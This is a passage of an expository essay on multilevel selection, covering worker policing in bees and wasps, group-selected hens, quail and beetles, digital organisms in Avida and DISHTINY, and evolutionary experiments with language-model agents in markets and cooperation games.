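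Workers do lay eggs in ordinary colonies. Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, chose four colonies in which most workers had an enzyme variant that their queen lacked. A newly laid egg contains only its mother's variants, so an egg with a variant the queen lacked must have come from a worker. Visscher found 8 such eggs among 413 collected within two hours of laying, but only 4 among 1,549 collected after a night in the hive. In a separate test, worker-laid eggs disappeared at about 2.6 per cent a minute, fast enough to remove half of them in 27 minutes.

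Visscher estimated that workers lay about 7 per cent of male eggs, after correcting for eggs that had already disappeared and for workers with the same variants as the queen. The data were consistent with 4 to 14 per cent. Yet only about one adult male in 1,000 is a worker's son. Because some workers do lay eggs, the conflict is actual as well as potential, although few workers take part. Visscher estimated that around 0.01 per cent of workers lay, or three or four bees in a hive of 35,000.

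### Separating policing from relatedness

Few workers lay eggs. They may hold back because they are closely related to the offspring they help to raise instead, or because policing makes laying pointless. Wenseleers and Ratnieks compared these explanations in the honeybee and nine wasp species, all with one queen per colony. They measured policing by how much less often worker-laid eggs survived than queen-laid ones, so 100 per cent means that no worker-laid eggs survived.

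| Species | Relatedness among workers | Effectiveness of policing | Workers with active ovaries, queen present | Workers with active ovaries, no queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98% | 0.07% | 36% |
| German wasp | 0.46 | 100% | 1.6% | 32% |
| Common wasp | 0.51 | 100% | 1.0% | 30% |
| Red wasp | 0.58 | 72% | 9.2% | 20% |
| Saxon wasp | 0.62 | 87% | 12% | 12% |
| Tree wasp | 0.68 | 92% | 9.3% | 14% |
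| European hornet | 0.68 | 98% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Norwegian wasp | 0.71 | 94% | 8.0% | 8% |
| Median wasp | 0.71 | 93% | 5.7% | 11% |
| *Polistes chinensis*, a paper wasp | 0.75 | 41% | 32% | 26% |

In colonies with a queen, fewer workers had active ovaries in species with more effective policing (a correlation of −0.94). More workers had active ovaries in species with higher relatedness (+0.82), which is the opposite of the pattern expected if relatedness were the main restraint. Policing explains this, because it tended to be less effective in those species, as expected from the arithmetic for males.

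Policing stops in colonies that have lost their queen, so the effect of relatedness can be measured separately there. In these colonies, species with higher relatedness had fewer workers with active ovaries (−0.79). Relatedness therefore does restrain workers, but in colonies with a queen the stronger effect of policing hides it. Without a queen, the share of honeybee workers with active ovaries rises about 500-fold.

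Ten species is a small sample, and *Polistes chinensis* is an outlier, but the pattern for policing is visible among the other nine. In the table, even fairly effective policing also appears to do little to discourage laying in some species. In the Saxon and Norwegian wasps, policing is 87 and 94 per cent effective, yet about the same share of workers have active ovaries with a queen as without one. In the median wasp, where policing is 93 per cent effective, the share is about half as large with a queen.

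A simple calculation shows why policing may have to be almost complete. Suppose that each surviving son of a worker replaces one of the queen's sons, and that the work she neglects for each egg costs the colony *d* of the queen's sons. Her genes gain 0.5 − 0.25 for each son that survives and lose 0.25 × *d* for each egg she lays. If a fraction *s* of her eggs survive, laying pays only when

*s* > *d*

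If an egg has a 10 per cent chance of surviving, it is worth laying unless doing so reduces the colony's output by the equivalent of more than a tenth of a male. In honeybees, where survival is 1.5 per cent, a reduction equivalent to one-fiftieth of a male is enough to make laying not worthwhile. Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004) use this kind of reasoning to explain why so few workers in many species try to reproduce, and why young females seldom try to develop as queens when others can stop them.

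Workers can have reasons to police each other besides low relatedness. Hornet workers are more closely related to each other's sons (0.34) than to the queen's (0.25), yet they destroy nearly all worker-laid eggs. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* points to another cause, the harm that worker reproduction does to the colony. A hornet worker passes on more of her genes by policing if raising another worker's son means the colony loses more than 0.34/0.25, or 1.36, of the queen's sons. This could happen if workers that lay eggs do much less work.

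That study compared 50 species and found little support for relatedness as the main explanation. A larger comparison by Wenseleers and Ratnieks, also from 2006, covered 109 species and found more policing where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons, as predicted. The two explanations are compatible, since selection can favour policing at any level of relatedness if worker reproduction harms the colony. Policing may also have begun as competition, with laying workers eating rival eggs to make room for their own.

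### Conflicts that ignorance prevents

Policing depends on workers telling the queen's eggs from workers' eggs, possibly by a chemical that the queen puts on hers. Workers do not need to know which worker laid an egg, only that the queen did not. They do not make this distinction among larvae, so a worker's son that survives the egg stage is safe from policing.

Other conflicts never become actual because workers lack the information to act on them, as when they cannot tell full sisters from half-sisters. In a honeybee colony with ten fathers, a worker has a relatedness of 0.75 to her full sisters, who make up a tenth of the female larvae, and 0.25 to the rest. If workers could identify their full sisters, they would gain by raising them as queens in preference to the other larvae. A worker who cannot tell them apart has the same expected relatedness of 0.30 to every female larva, so she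 has no reason to favor one over another.

Selection might even favor larvae whose scent does not reveal their father. A larva whose scent did reveal this would get extra care from the tenth of the workers that shared its father, but might lose care from the other nine-tenths.

Workers' ability to tell male from female young can also create conflict. West and colleagues note that if the queen has mated once and workers cannot tell the sexes apart, a worker's average relatedness to her siblings is 0.5, the same as to her own offspring. If workers can tell them apart, their genes gain more from raising sisters (0.75) than daughters (0.5), but more from raising sons (0.5) than brothers (0.25).

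This kind of suppression takes no effort or resources for a colony to maintain, but it lasts only while the information is missing. Policing, by contrast, fails when workers lack the information to recognize the eggs they should remove.

### The dispute over how insect societies began

Honeybee policing evolved late, because the first colonies with permanent workers had queens that mated once. Jacobus Boomsma concludes that conflict and its suppression had very little to do with the origin of such societies. Under lifelong monogamy, a helper is equally related to siblings and offspring, so selection favors helping if it produces even slightly more young than breeding would. If this advantage lasts enough generations, whole groups of offspring can evolve into workers that cannot mate. Boomsma treats this loss of the ability to mate as the major transition, and policing as affecting only what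 evolves afterwards.

Bourke agrees that relatedness is equal but argues that this determines only the first of three decisions leading to a permanent worker caste. The values below are for termites, whose males and females are both diploid.

| Decision | Relatedness for the individual that decides | Relatedness for others |
|---|---|---|
| Stay and help, or leave and breed | Siblings 0.5, own offspring 0.5 | The same for every potential helper |
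| As a larva, become a worker or a queen | Own offspring 0.5, a sibling's offspring 0.25 | Queen and adult workers are equally related to all the larvae |
| As an adult worker, lose or keep the ability to replace the queen | Siblings 0.5, own offspring 0.5 | If she takes over, the queen exchanges offspring (0.5) for grandchildren (0.25), and other workers exchange siblings (0.5) for nieces and nephews (0.25) |

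The first decision involves no conflict among the helpers. The second does involve conflict, because a colony needs only a certain number of queens. If one larva becomes a worker, another can become a queen in her place, so the first larva gives up her own offspring and gets nieces and nephews instead. Even in ants, bees and wasps, a female's relatedness to a full sister's offspring is 0.375, less than the 0.5 to her own. For the adults, it makes no difference which larva becomes a queen.

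Conflict over whether a female larva becomes a queen or a worker often doesn't play out, because adults can control the larva's development, for instance through the food they provide. It can play out where larvae have more control. In *Melipona* stingless bees, 5 to 14 per cent of females develop as queens, far more than the colony needs, and each surplus queen leaves the colony with one fewer worker.

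In the third decision, replacing the queen does not change the worker's own genetic return, but it lowers the return for the queen and the other workers. This equality also assumes that the queen stays alive and fertile. In a small colony, where she may die early and has few possible successors, workers could gain by keeping the ability to mate. Bourke therefore expects that the first workers resisted losing this ability until colonies became too large for any one worker to have much chance of replacing the queen.

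These conflicts do not arise among clonal cells. A germ line also consists of many cells, so it does not depend on one individual staying alive. Bourke therefore agrees with Boomsma about the origin of multicellular life but not about the origin of insect societies.

The third decision matters only if workers could once mate with outsiders and remain in the colony. Boomsma holds that societies with permanent worker castes evolved only from groups closed to outsiders, and Bourke acknowledges that the family trees of living species partly support this. But solitary female wasps and bees often mate with outsiders while based at a nest, so Bourke sees no reason to rule out an open stage. Bumblebees have had castes for 25 to 40 million years, yet their workers still have the organ in which queens store sperm. *Unexpected worker mating and colony-founding in a superorganism* (2023) reports that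 these workers can mate and found colonies. The ability may persist because bumblebee queens sometimes die early. The finding favours Bourke's view that workers lost their reproductive abilities gradually, but it cannot show whether the ancestral colonies were open.

Bourke also questions whether outside conditions could have made helping worthwhile for so many uninterrupted generations. He suggests instead that reducing conflict made colonies more productive and therefore larger. In larger colonies, each worker had less chance of replacing the queen, which further reduced conflict and favoured more specialized workers. *Larger colony sizes favour greater division of labour between queens and workers*, an analysis of 47 ant species, supports part of this argument, finding that larger colonies favour a greater size difference between queens and workers. It did not test whether reduced conflict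 made colonies larger.

Later debate has mostly concerned monogamy. In 2024, Rees-Baylis, Pen and Kreider published a model in which mothers produced undersized offspring that stayed to help, even when the mothers had mated several times. da Silva (2024), *Eusocial workers must evolve before maternal control*, objected that a mother gains from undersized offspring only if small offspring already tend to stay and help. Otherwise the offspring leave and breed poorly. Boomsma (2025), *Maternal manipulation in the social Hymenoptera*, objected that the model describes flexible helpers in a family of bees that never evolved fixed castes. Boomsma accepted that mothers may manipulate such helpers to some extent, but denied that coercion can establish a permanent worker caste.

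*Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality*, a 2025 model, finds that societies with workers could evolve even if queens mated two or three times, provided colonies grew fast enough. With growth rates measured in the paper wasp *Polistes gallicus*, however, they could evolve only if queens mated once. This supports the view that, in practice, monogamy is a condition for workers to evolve. The result does not address Bourke's point about caste, because conflict over caste exists under monogamy too.

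On the evidence so far, Bourke is right that potential conflict existed when permanent castes first evolved, since this follows from the relatedness values. How much it mattered is harder to establish. If adults controlled the larvae's food and workers could not mate with outsiders, potential conflicts over caste and replacement may rarely have become actual conflicts, and permanent castes would have originated much as Boomsma describes.

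Boomsma and Bourke also disagree about how much damage conflict does once castes exist. Boomsma holds that conflict in a closed colony affects how the colony divides its resources, for example between males and females, but not how well it obtains them. Bourke replies that workers that could lay eggs may work less, and that in some species they kill the queen.

### When a colony can count as one individual

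Biologists often describe a colony as if it were a single animal adapted to leave as many offspring as possible. Twyman and Gardner (2026), in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, worked out when the mathematics of selection justifies this. In their model, each colony has one queen and a fixed number of workers that never reproduce. All selection is then between colonies, and the Price equation reduces to

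change in average genetic value = Cov(*w*, *p*)

where *w* is a colony's expected number of surviving offspring relative to the average and *p* is the queen's genetic value for the trait. Since there is no selection inside colonies to oppose it, any heritable change that raises a colony's reproduction is favoured.

This holds whether the colony's traits depend on the queen's genes, the workers' genes or both. If workers' genes matter, the queen must share some of them, because only she can pass them on, but any relatedness above zero is enough. So once workers are sterile, queens can mate with many males without ending colony-level adaptation. If multiple mating makes the colony more productive, for example by giving the queen more sperm, selection will favour it. The model covers what happens after workers become sterile, so it is consistent with the evidence that permanent castes evolved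 under monogamy.

The result no longer holds if workers lay eggs or a second queen reproduces, because selection then also acts inside colonies. Complete reproductive monopoly by one queen is rare, and biologists have described it only in some stingless bees and some ants. Honeybees do not meet this strict standard because about one male in 1,000 is a worker's son. West and colleagues still count honeybees as having completed a major transition, because they require only that conflict be negligible. In ants, bees and wasps, they regard control of conflict over who produces males as an extra step towards a major transition, and multiple mating and policing can provide that control.

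### A worker lineage that escaped policing

Honeybee workers can police only the eggs they recognize as worker-laid. In the Cape honeybee, a subspecies from the southern tip of Africa, one lineage of workers lays eggs that escape this policing. Cape workers can produce daughters without mating. After the cell division that normally halves the number of chromosomes, two of the resulting nuclei fuse, so the egg again has two sets. The daughter is nearly a clone of her mother, with relatedness close to 1, compared with 0.5 for a son.

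A Cape worker's daughter is almost a copy of her mother, so other workers in the colony are as closely related to the daughter as to the mother, on average 0.25 + 0.5/*k*. Their average relatedness to the queen's daughters is the same. Relatedness therefore gives Cape workers no reason to prefer the queen's daughters to each other's, however many males the queen has mated with. They could still have a reason to police if laying workers lowered the colony's output.

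In 1990, beekeepers moved Cape honeybee colonies to northern South Africa, where they kept another subspecies, the African honeybee. Cape workers entered the African colonies, and the descendants of one of them spread from hive to hive as a parasite. In 2002, Stephen Martin, Francis Ratnieks and colleagues identified two abilities that make this possible. The parasites activate their ovaries even when the host colony has a queen, and many of their eggs survive because host workers, which normally destroy worker-laid eggs, leave them alone.

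Host workers then raise the parasite's daughters, which also lay eggs and do little of the colony's work. The parasites also produce queen-like scents. The host queen usually disappears, and no new host workers replace those that die. As the workforce shrinks, the colony fails, and surviving parasites move to other colonies. The lineage has killed many managed colonies this way.

In an ordinary colony, harm to the colony reduces the spread of a laying worker's genes, because the queen's offspring carry some of the same genes. The parasites are not close relatives of their hosts, so a host colony's death does little to reduce the spread of their genes as long as some of them reach another colony. Like a transmissible cancer, the parasite lineage keeps its adaptations when a host dies. Beekeeping probably helps the parasites spread, because beekeepers keep many hives close together and move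 them around.

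## Hens, beetles and digital organisms selected in groups

Beekeepers helped a parasite by accident when they moved Cape honeybees north. Breeders deliberately influence which animals leave offspring, and they can choose either the individuals that perform best or the groups that do. The two choices can have opposite effects on how animals treat each other. Researchers have also studied groups of small computer programs, using a rule they wrote to determine which ones leave offspring.

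### Hens selected by the cage

Hens that share a cage peck each other, sometimes to death, so egg producers often trim their beaks. William Muir, a poultry geneticist at Purdue University, wanted hens that could live together with untrimmed beaks. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes an experiment that began in 1982 with White Leghorns. Muir housed the daughters of each rooster together, nine to a cage according to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*. He kept or rejected each family as a whole, depending on how well its hens survived and laid.

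| | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died within a year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per living hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per year for each hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Survival roughly doubled, mainly in the first three generations, while the rate of laying rose by about a third. Most of the extra eggs therefore came from improved survival.

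As a control, Muir kept an unselected line in one-bird cages, where 9.1 per cent of the hens died in generation 6. The selected hens therefore survived about as well in shared cages as unselected hens did alone. But better conditions could account for some of the improvement, because the control does not show how many unselected hens would have died in shared cages that year.

### Why the best layer may be the wrong choice

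Suppose a peaceful hen lays 240 eggs a year if her eight cage-mates are also peaceful. A bully lays 30 more than she would if peaceful, but causes each cage-mate to lay 10 fewer.

| Bullies in the cage | Eggs per bully | Eggs per peaceful hen | Eggs per cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 240 | 2,160 |
| 1 | 270 | 230 | 2,110 |
| 3 | 250 | 210 | 2,010 |
| 9 | 190 | – | 1,710 |

In every mixed cage, a bully lays 40 more eggs than a peaceful hen. A breeder who keeps the best layer from each cage will therefore breed bullies, and output will fall. A breeder who keeps the best cages will breed peaceful hens. If a trait adds *d* to a hen's own output and *s* to that of each cage-mate, one hen with the trait changes the output of a cage of *n* hens by

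*d* + (*n* − 1)*s*

For a bully, this is 30 − 80, or −50. Her own egg count does not include the 80 eggs that the others lose.

Testing each hen alone does not solve the problem, because it cannot show whether she would harm cage-mates. In Prosocial World's interview *When the Strong Outbreed the Weak* (2016), Muir says that commercial breeders made little progress with single cages, which they used because they could not tell which hen in a shared cage had laid an egg.

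This casts doubt on a popular account of the experiment. In Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, the biologist David Sloan Wilson writes that Muir also bred the most productive hen from each cage, and that within six generations the hens were killing each other. But Muir would have had the same difficulty telling whose eggs were whose. In the interview, he mentions using a company's birds to demonstrate his results. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Craig and Muir, 1996) likewise compared the selected hens with a commercial strain and an unselected line. However, *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* (Muir, Bijma and Schinckel, 2013) states that individual and group selection started from the same base population. If the aggressive hens were a commercial strain, they also differed from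 Muir's hens in ancestry, and the comparison is weaker than the popular account suggests.

Experiments with Japanese quail avoid this uncertainty. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* describes two lines that researchers selected for six-week weight under limited feeding. In the first line, they counted only the effect of a bird's genes on its own growth. Weight did not increase, and more birds died. In the second, they also counted the genes' effects on cage-mates, and weight rose by about half a gram per hatch.

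Muir and colleagues' genetic estimates for these quail explain the lack of progress in the first line. Genes that made a bird heavier tended to make each of its 15 cage-mates slightly lighter. In the units of their model, selection on a bird's own weight adds 24.6 through the bird itself and subtracts 1.2 through each cage-mate, or 18 in total, which leaves about a quarter of the gain.

### Beetles selected by group size

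Muir says he expected the result with hens because of his doctoral work on the flour beetle *Tribolium castaneum*. When he selected beetles that could survive in groups on little food, they evolved to grow faster, pupate first and eat the slower pupae.

Michael Wade tested selection among groups of the same species in the 1970s. He started each group with 16 adults and counted the adults 37 days later. Each scheme had 48 groups:

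- **Large groups:** the group with the most adults founded as many new groups of 16 as it could, then the next largest did the same, until there were 48 again.
- **Small groups:** the same procedure, starting with the group that had the fewest adults.
- **No choice among groups:** every group founded exactly one new group, so selection could act only within groups.

Without any choice among groups, the average number of adults fell from more than 200 to about 50 in nine rounds. Wade attributed the decline to selection within groups, although inbreeding may also have contributed. The other two schemes changed group size in the intended directions, often within three or four rounds. At times, group sizes under these schemes differed from those under the third by more than 200 per cent.

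### Kinship and other explanations

Muir's caged hens were half-sisters, and critics think this kinship explains his success. *Productive chickens* (2013), a blog post, points out that the poultry scientist J. V. Craig had proposed housing and selecting hens by family in 1982, and had called it kin selection. Wilson replies that kinship cannot explain the difference between Muir's two methods because both used sisters, but he is relying on the popular account of the experiment. In the 1996 experiment, the selected hens lived with sisters and Muir chose them by family, while the control hens lived alone and he did not select them, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of kinship from that of choosing groups.

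Kinship has an effect if a breeder ranks all the hens in a flock by their own output. Hamilton's rule then applies, with *r* as the relatedness between cage-mates, and bullying spreads when

*d* + *r*(*n* − 1)*s* > 0

With the numbers above, the left side is +30 for unrelated hens, +10 for half-sisters and −10 for full sisters. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* explains that housing relatives together helps because a bird's own score then reflects some of the harm or benefit its genes cause. But if the breeder keeps the best hen from each cage, kinship cannot reverse the result, because a bully always lays more than a peaceful hen in the same cage.

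Muir and colleagues kept quail in cages of 16, either all from one father or all from different fathers, and selected for weight with the same statistical method. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per round of selection in the family cages and by 0.13 grams in the mixed cages, a gain not distinguishable from zero. In the later rounds, 6.6 per cent of birds in family cages died from fighting and cannibalism, compared with 8.5 per cent in mixed cages.

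Who shared a cage therefore mattered a great deal. But the method used relatives' weights to judge each bird, so in family cages it also selected partly on the cage's performance. The experiment does not separate the effect of relatedness itself from the effect of this partial group score.

In Wade's beetle experiment, all the founders of a new group came from one parent group, so relatedness within groups increased in all three schemes. Group size still fell when every group founded one new group. Kinship alone did not prevent the decline, because groups of helpful relatives could not leave more descendants than other groups. Kin-selection theory also predicts this, since relatives who compete only with each other gain little by helping.

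Group selection can work even when a group's founders are not close relatives. Wilson and William Swenson grew plants in pots of sterilized soil, adding to each pot six grams of soil from a single blended batch, so microbes in the same pot were at first no more closely related than microbes in different pots. For each new round, the researchers took soil from under the largest plants in one line and the smallest in another. Over several rounds, the lines came to differ in how well plants grew. Muir says that group selection does not work very well in randomly formed groups of animals, though it does not make matters worse. Kinship helps because it makes groups differ more from one another.

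Aarssen (2008), in *Group-Selection for ‘Goodness’*, raises a different objection, that the hens may not have become cooperative. By choosing productive cages, Muir may have favoured subordinate hens that avoid fights and lay a few eggs on leftover food, while one or two aggressive hens still dominate each cage. Aarssen offers an analogy with plants but no measurements of hens. Muir and colleagues report that the group-selected hens had nearly perfect plumage and few or no deaths, so any remaining aggression did little damage. Whether or not the hens became cooperative, choosing by cage favoured those that did less harm to their cage-mates.

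### Avida: worker cells and reproductive cells

In Avida, a software system for studying evolution, short computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Somatic Cells under the Dirty Work Hypothesis* (2014), Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues used a system based on Avida to test whether work that damages a cell's genes can lead to a separate germ line. The programs served as cells and lived in 400 groups of up to 25.

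The researchers programmed these rules. Cells collect resources by computing logic functions, and the whole group shares the credit. When a group has 500 units of resources, one of its cells founds a new group, which replaces another group chosen at random. Eight of the nine functions can damage the cell that computes them by changing instructions in its program. Any cell can be the founder unless it or one of its ancestors has run an instruction called *block_propagation*. The first cells lacked this instruction, so mutation had to introduce it, and evolution determined which cells ran it.

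Goldsby and colleagues ran the experiment 30 times at each level of damage. At one intermediate level, each instruction had a 0.075 per cent chance of changing whenever a cell computed a damaging function. About 72 per cent of cells evolved to give up the chance of founding a group, and these worker cells did 99 per cent of the damaging work. The average worker computed damaging functions 64 times, enough to change about 5 per cent of its instructions, while the average reproductive cell computed them less than once.

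Few workers evolved when the functions caused no damage, because the reproductive cells needed no protection. Few evolved at the highest levels of damage either, because the functions ruined any cell that computed them.

Some cells took on most of the damaging functions while they could still start new groups, and only later lost that ability. When the researchers spread the damage evenly among the cells that could reproduce, only about 6 per cent of cells became workers.

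A worker can still exploit its group by regaining the chance to reproduce. In a full group with 18 workers and 7 reproductive cells, one such mutant would have a one in eight chance of founding the next group. Goldsby and colleagues disabled *block_propagation* in some cells of the evolved groups. These defectors became more common at first and then died out, because they passed on damaged programs and the groups they founded did worse. Selection among groups therefore removed them without policing. The rules made this easier because every group started from one cell and grew through only a few cell divisions.

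### DISHTINY: groups that form as cells divide

Avida's rules copied a group in a step separate from the reproduction of its members. *Toward Open-Ended Fraternal Transitions in Individuality* (Moreno and Ofria, 2018) describes DISHTINY, a system in which groups grow and reproduce only through the reproduction of their cells. A cell with enough resources places a daughter on a neighbouring tile of a grid, replacing any cell already there. The daughter either joins its parent's group or starts a new one, so each group descends from one cell. Small groups are nested inside larger ones.

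Moreno and Ofria built in a reward for groups of the right size. Resources spread across the grid in waves that stopped at a fixed distance. Cells in a group became active together as a wave passed and gained 1 unit each, but active cells beyond the wave's reach lost 5, so groups that were too small missed much of the resource and groups that were too large lost what they had. Moreno and Ofria also designed the possible behaviours, and only 15 numbers in each cell evolved. These controlled such things as how much the cell shared and how likely a daughter with a new mutation was to destroy itself.

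In all 50 runs, the most common type of cell never placed a daughter on top of a member of its own large group, so cells in the middle of a large group stopped reproducing and only those at the edge continued. In 33 runs, the most common type put most of its resources into a pool for the large group, and in 16 it put most or all of them into a pool for the small group. Cells that shared with the large group won all 50 direct contests with the other types, but these were run without mutation, so no new defectors could arise.

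A control tested whether recognizing relatives was enough to make cells cooperate. Group membership still identified kin, but being in a group no longer helped cells collect resources. Cells still shared and avoided replacing each other. However, the chance that a mutated daughter in the same group would destroy itself fell to 0.20, below the 0.50 expected if selection had no effect. In the main experiment, it averaged 0.68 in the runs where the most common type shared with the large group. Moreno and Ofria suggest that mutants did less harm in the control because growing too large carried no penalty for groups. The control also had more resources and much faster generations, which could have affected the result.

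Moreno and Ofria did not introduce defectors, so their evidence on exploitation is indirect. Selection for self-destruction suggests that mutants harmed their groups. Even cells that shared mainly with the large group kept something for the small group or themselves, possibly as protection against mutants elsewhere in the large group.

It is also unclear whether the large groups evolved from cooperation in the small ones, because the designed behaviours allowed cells to skip that stage. In *Exploring Evolved Multicellular Life Histories in a Open-Ended Digital Evolution System* (2021), Moreno and Ofria replaced the fixed behaviours with evolving programs and again found sharing, division of reproduction and beneficial self-destruction. But a later version, in *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (2024), still rewards medium-sized groups and penalizes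 oversized ones. *Emergent Collective Reproduction via Evolving Neuronal Flocks* (2024) contrasts DISHTINY with VitaNova, in which agents form reproducing groups without a direct reward. DISHTINY shows what can evolve when the environment rewards groups, but it doesn't test how often such an environment would arise.

### The unit on which success is scored

In these cases, how members treat one another depends on whether success is scored by individual or by group. A hen or quail can do well by harming its cage-mates if a breeder scores individuals, but that harm counts against it if the breeder scores the whole group. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* applies the same reasoning to scientists and recommends evaluating groups as well as individuals.

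Selecting groups by a score does not always favour kindness. Wade's selection for small groups favoured anything that reduced the number of adults, and changes in cannibalism helped cause the differences between his selection schemes. A group's score also doesn't measure what happens when its members meet outsiders. Muir recounts that the pig-breeding company Newsham Hybrids used group selection and soon had pigs that got along much better. New owners then discarded these lines because the pigs lost fights when farmers mixed them with other breeds.

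## Language-model agents put under selection

Breeders of hens and pigs choose what to score, which determines which animals leave offspring. Researchers have begun to do the same with AI agents. They let agents play a game or do a job, copy those that earn the most, and watch what spreads. The researchers build Lewontin's three conditions into these experiments. An agent may inherit a piece of advice, a set of instructions or the choice of language model from another agent.

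### Inherited prompts

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an early experiment in which 12 agents played a donation game. Each agent started with 10 units. In every round, the agents were paired, and one member of each pair could give units to the other, who received double the amount. Donors could see what the recipient had recently given to someone else. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived, and six new ones read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. The survivors' strategies provided heredity, randomness in the language model's output provided variation, and an agent's final wealth was its fitness.

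Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though in only three of five runs. It fell slightly with GPT-4o and showed no reliable trend with Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the best run with Claude, new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while in the best run with GPT-4o they were often less generous. Cooperation may therefore have changed because of how each model rewrites advice, regardless of which agents survived. All three models are now out of date, but this problem also affects later ones. The Price equation has a separate term for systematic differences between parents and offspring, and there is no reason to assume it is zero for language models.

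Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, dealt with this problem by also running their experiment without selection. Twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions given with every task. An agent that ran out of money left the market, and its replacement received a reworded copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents. Agents therefore inherited prompts, rewording supplied variation, and fitness depended on profit.

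Every answer earned 100 units of currency. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, so an agent made money on average only if it was right more than 80 per cent of the time. The other market charged 1 unit for each token (a short piece of text) that the agent wrote, so an agent made money only if it used fewer than 100 per answer. In both markets, the average agent initially lost about 210 units a round, enough to use up its starting balance of 1,000 in five rounds. In the runs without selection, agents neither earned nor lost money, and each round the researchers removed two at random and replaced them with reworded copies of other randomly chosen agents.

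| | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Market that fined errors | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Market that charged for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| No selection | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

Accuracy rose even without selection. This could be chance, since there were only ten runs, or rewording may tend to produce prompts with instructions to work more carefully. The effect of selection is the difference between the runs with selection and these neutral runs. By that measure, selection raised accuracy in the first market and lowered both accuracy and token use in the second. Token use also rose in the first market, but selection may not have caused that.

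The second market did not reward wrong answers, but prompts that saved tokens also led to errors, because agents that write out their working use more tokens and are more often right. Surviving prompts included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, all the agents at the end descended from a single founder. The agents had no memory and no information about payments, so they could not have planned to skip the working. Bullying can spread among hens as a similar side effect when a breeder who wants only eggs keeps the best layer from each cage.

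### A pool that six players have to fill

An agent's earnings in this market did not depend on what the others did, but they do in the game that Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, all players keep whatever they did not contribute. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability *p*.

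If everyone in a group pays an equal share of the target, 20 units, each member keeps 20. If nobody pays, each keeps 40(1 − *p*) on average, where *p* is the risk. Reaching the target is therefore better for the group only if the risk is above one half. At a risk of 90 per cent, members keep 20 units each by reaching the target, compared with an average of 4 if nobody pays.

The researchers ran 3,950 games with five models of the kind a company might use for large numbers of agents: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and xAI's Grok 4.20. In 1,450 games, all six players ran on the same model. In 1,000, one model played with five scripted partners, and in 1,500, two models played together. The next table covers 550 of the games with a single model, at risks from zero to 100 per cent. The best possible payoff across these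 risks averages 25.5 units per player.

| Model | Average contribution at zero risk | Games that reached the target | Expected payoff per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

Four of the models contributed close to the equal share at every positive level of risk. Grok contributed far more and kept contributing after the pool was full. Qwen usually contributed 2 units in every round except the last, when it contributed nothing, so its groups almost always just missed the target. Four of the five models also contributed when there was no risk, although doing so only reduced their own payoff.

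When asked separately, Claude, Gemini and GPT could usually identify the strategy with the higher payoff at a given risk, but in the game they contributed almost the same amount whatever the risk. Telling the models that only their own payoff mattered made Claude and Gemini contribute almost nothing at zero risk, but they still contributed about 20 units at a risk of 10 per cent. Under this instruction, only GPT went from contributing little at low risk to contributing the equal share at high risk. With scripted partners, the models played exactly the best response in 186 of 1,000 games, and in all 186 the best response was to contribute the equal share.

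These language-model agents behave more like animals with inherited habits than like players who work out which choices benefit them. If cooperation changes in a population of them, the most likely reason is that one model has replaced another.

### Why the lowest contributor earns most at its table

All six players at a table share the same pool and the same risk, so their payoffs differ only by what each one contributed. If player *i* contributes *x*ᵢ and player *j* contributes *x*ⱼ, the expected payoff of *i* exceeds that of *j* by

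*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ if the pool reaches the target, and (1 − *p*)(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ) if it does not.

Either way, the player who contributed less ends with more, except when the game fails at a risk of 100 per cent and everyone ends with nothing.

Suppose that five players contribute 20 units each and the sixth contributes 18, so the pool reaches only 118. At a risk of 90 per cent, the five can expect to keep 2 units each and the sixth can expect to keep 2.2. By holding back 2 units, the sixth player has reduced its own expected payoff from 20 to 2.2, but it still does better than the other five.

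Qwen had much the same effect in real games. Groups of six Gemini players reached the target in all 60 of their games at risks of 10, 50 and 90 per cent, but groups of five Gemini players and one Qwen player reached it in only 11 of 30. At a risk of 90 per cent, a Gemini player's expected payoff fell from 20 units to 9.2 when a Qwen player replaced one of the six, and the Qwen player's was 9.5.

### One table or many

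Huynh and colleagues then used the measured payoffs to calculate which model would spread if agents imitated those that earned more. Here an agent's heritable trait is the model it runs on, the variation consists of the five models, and fitness is the average expected payoff. At each step, one agent compares itself with another and switches to the other's model with probability

1/(1 + e^(−*d*))

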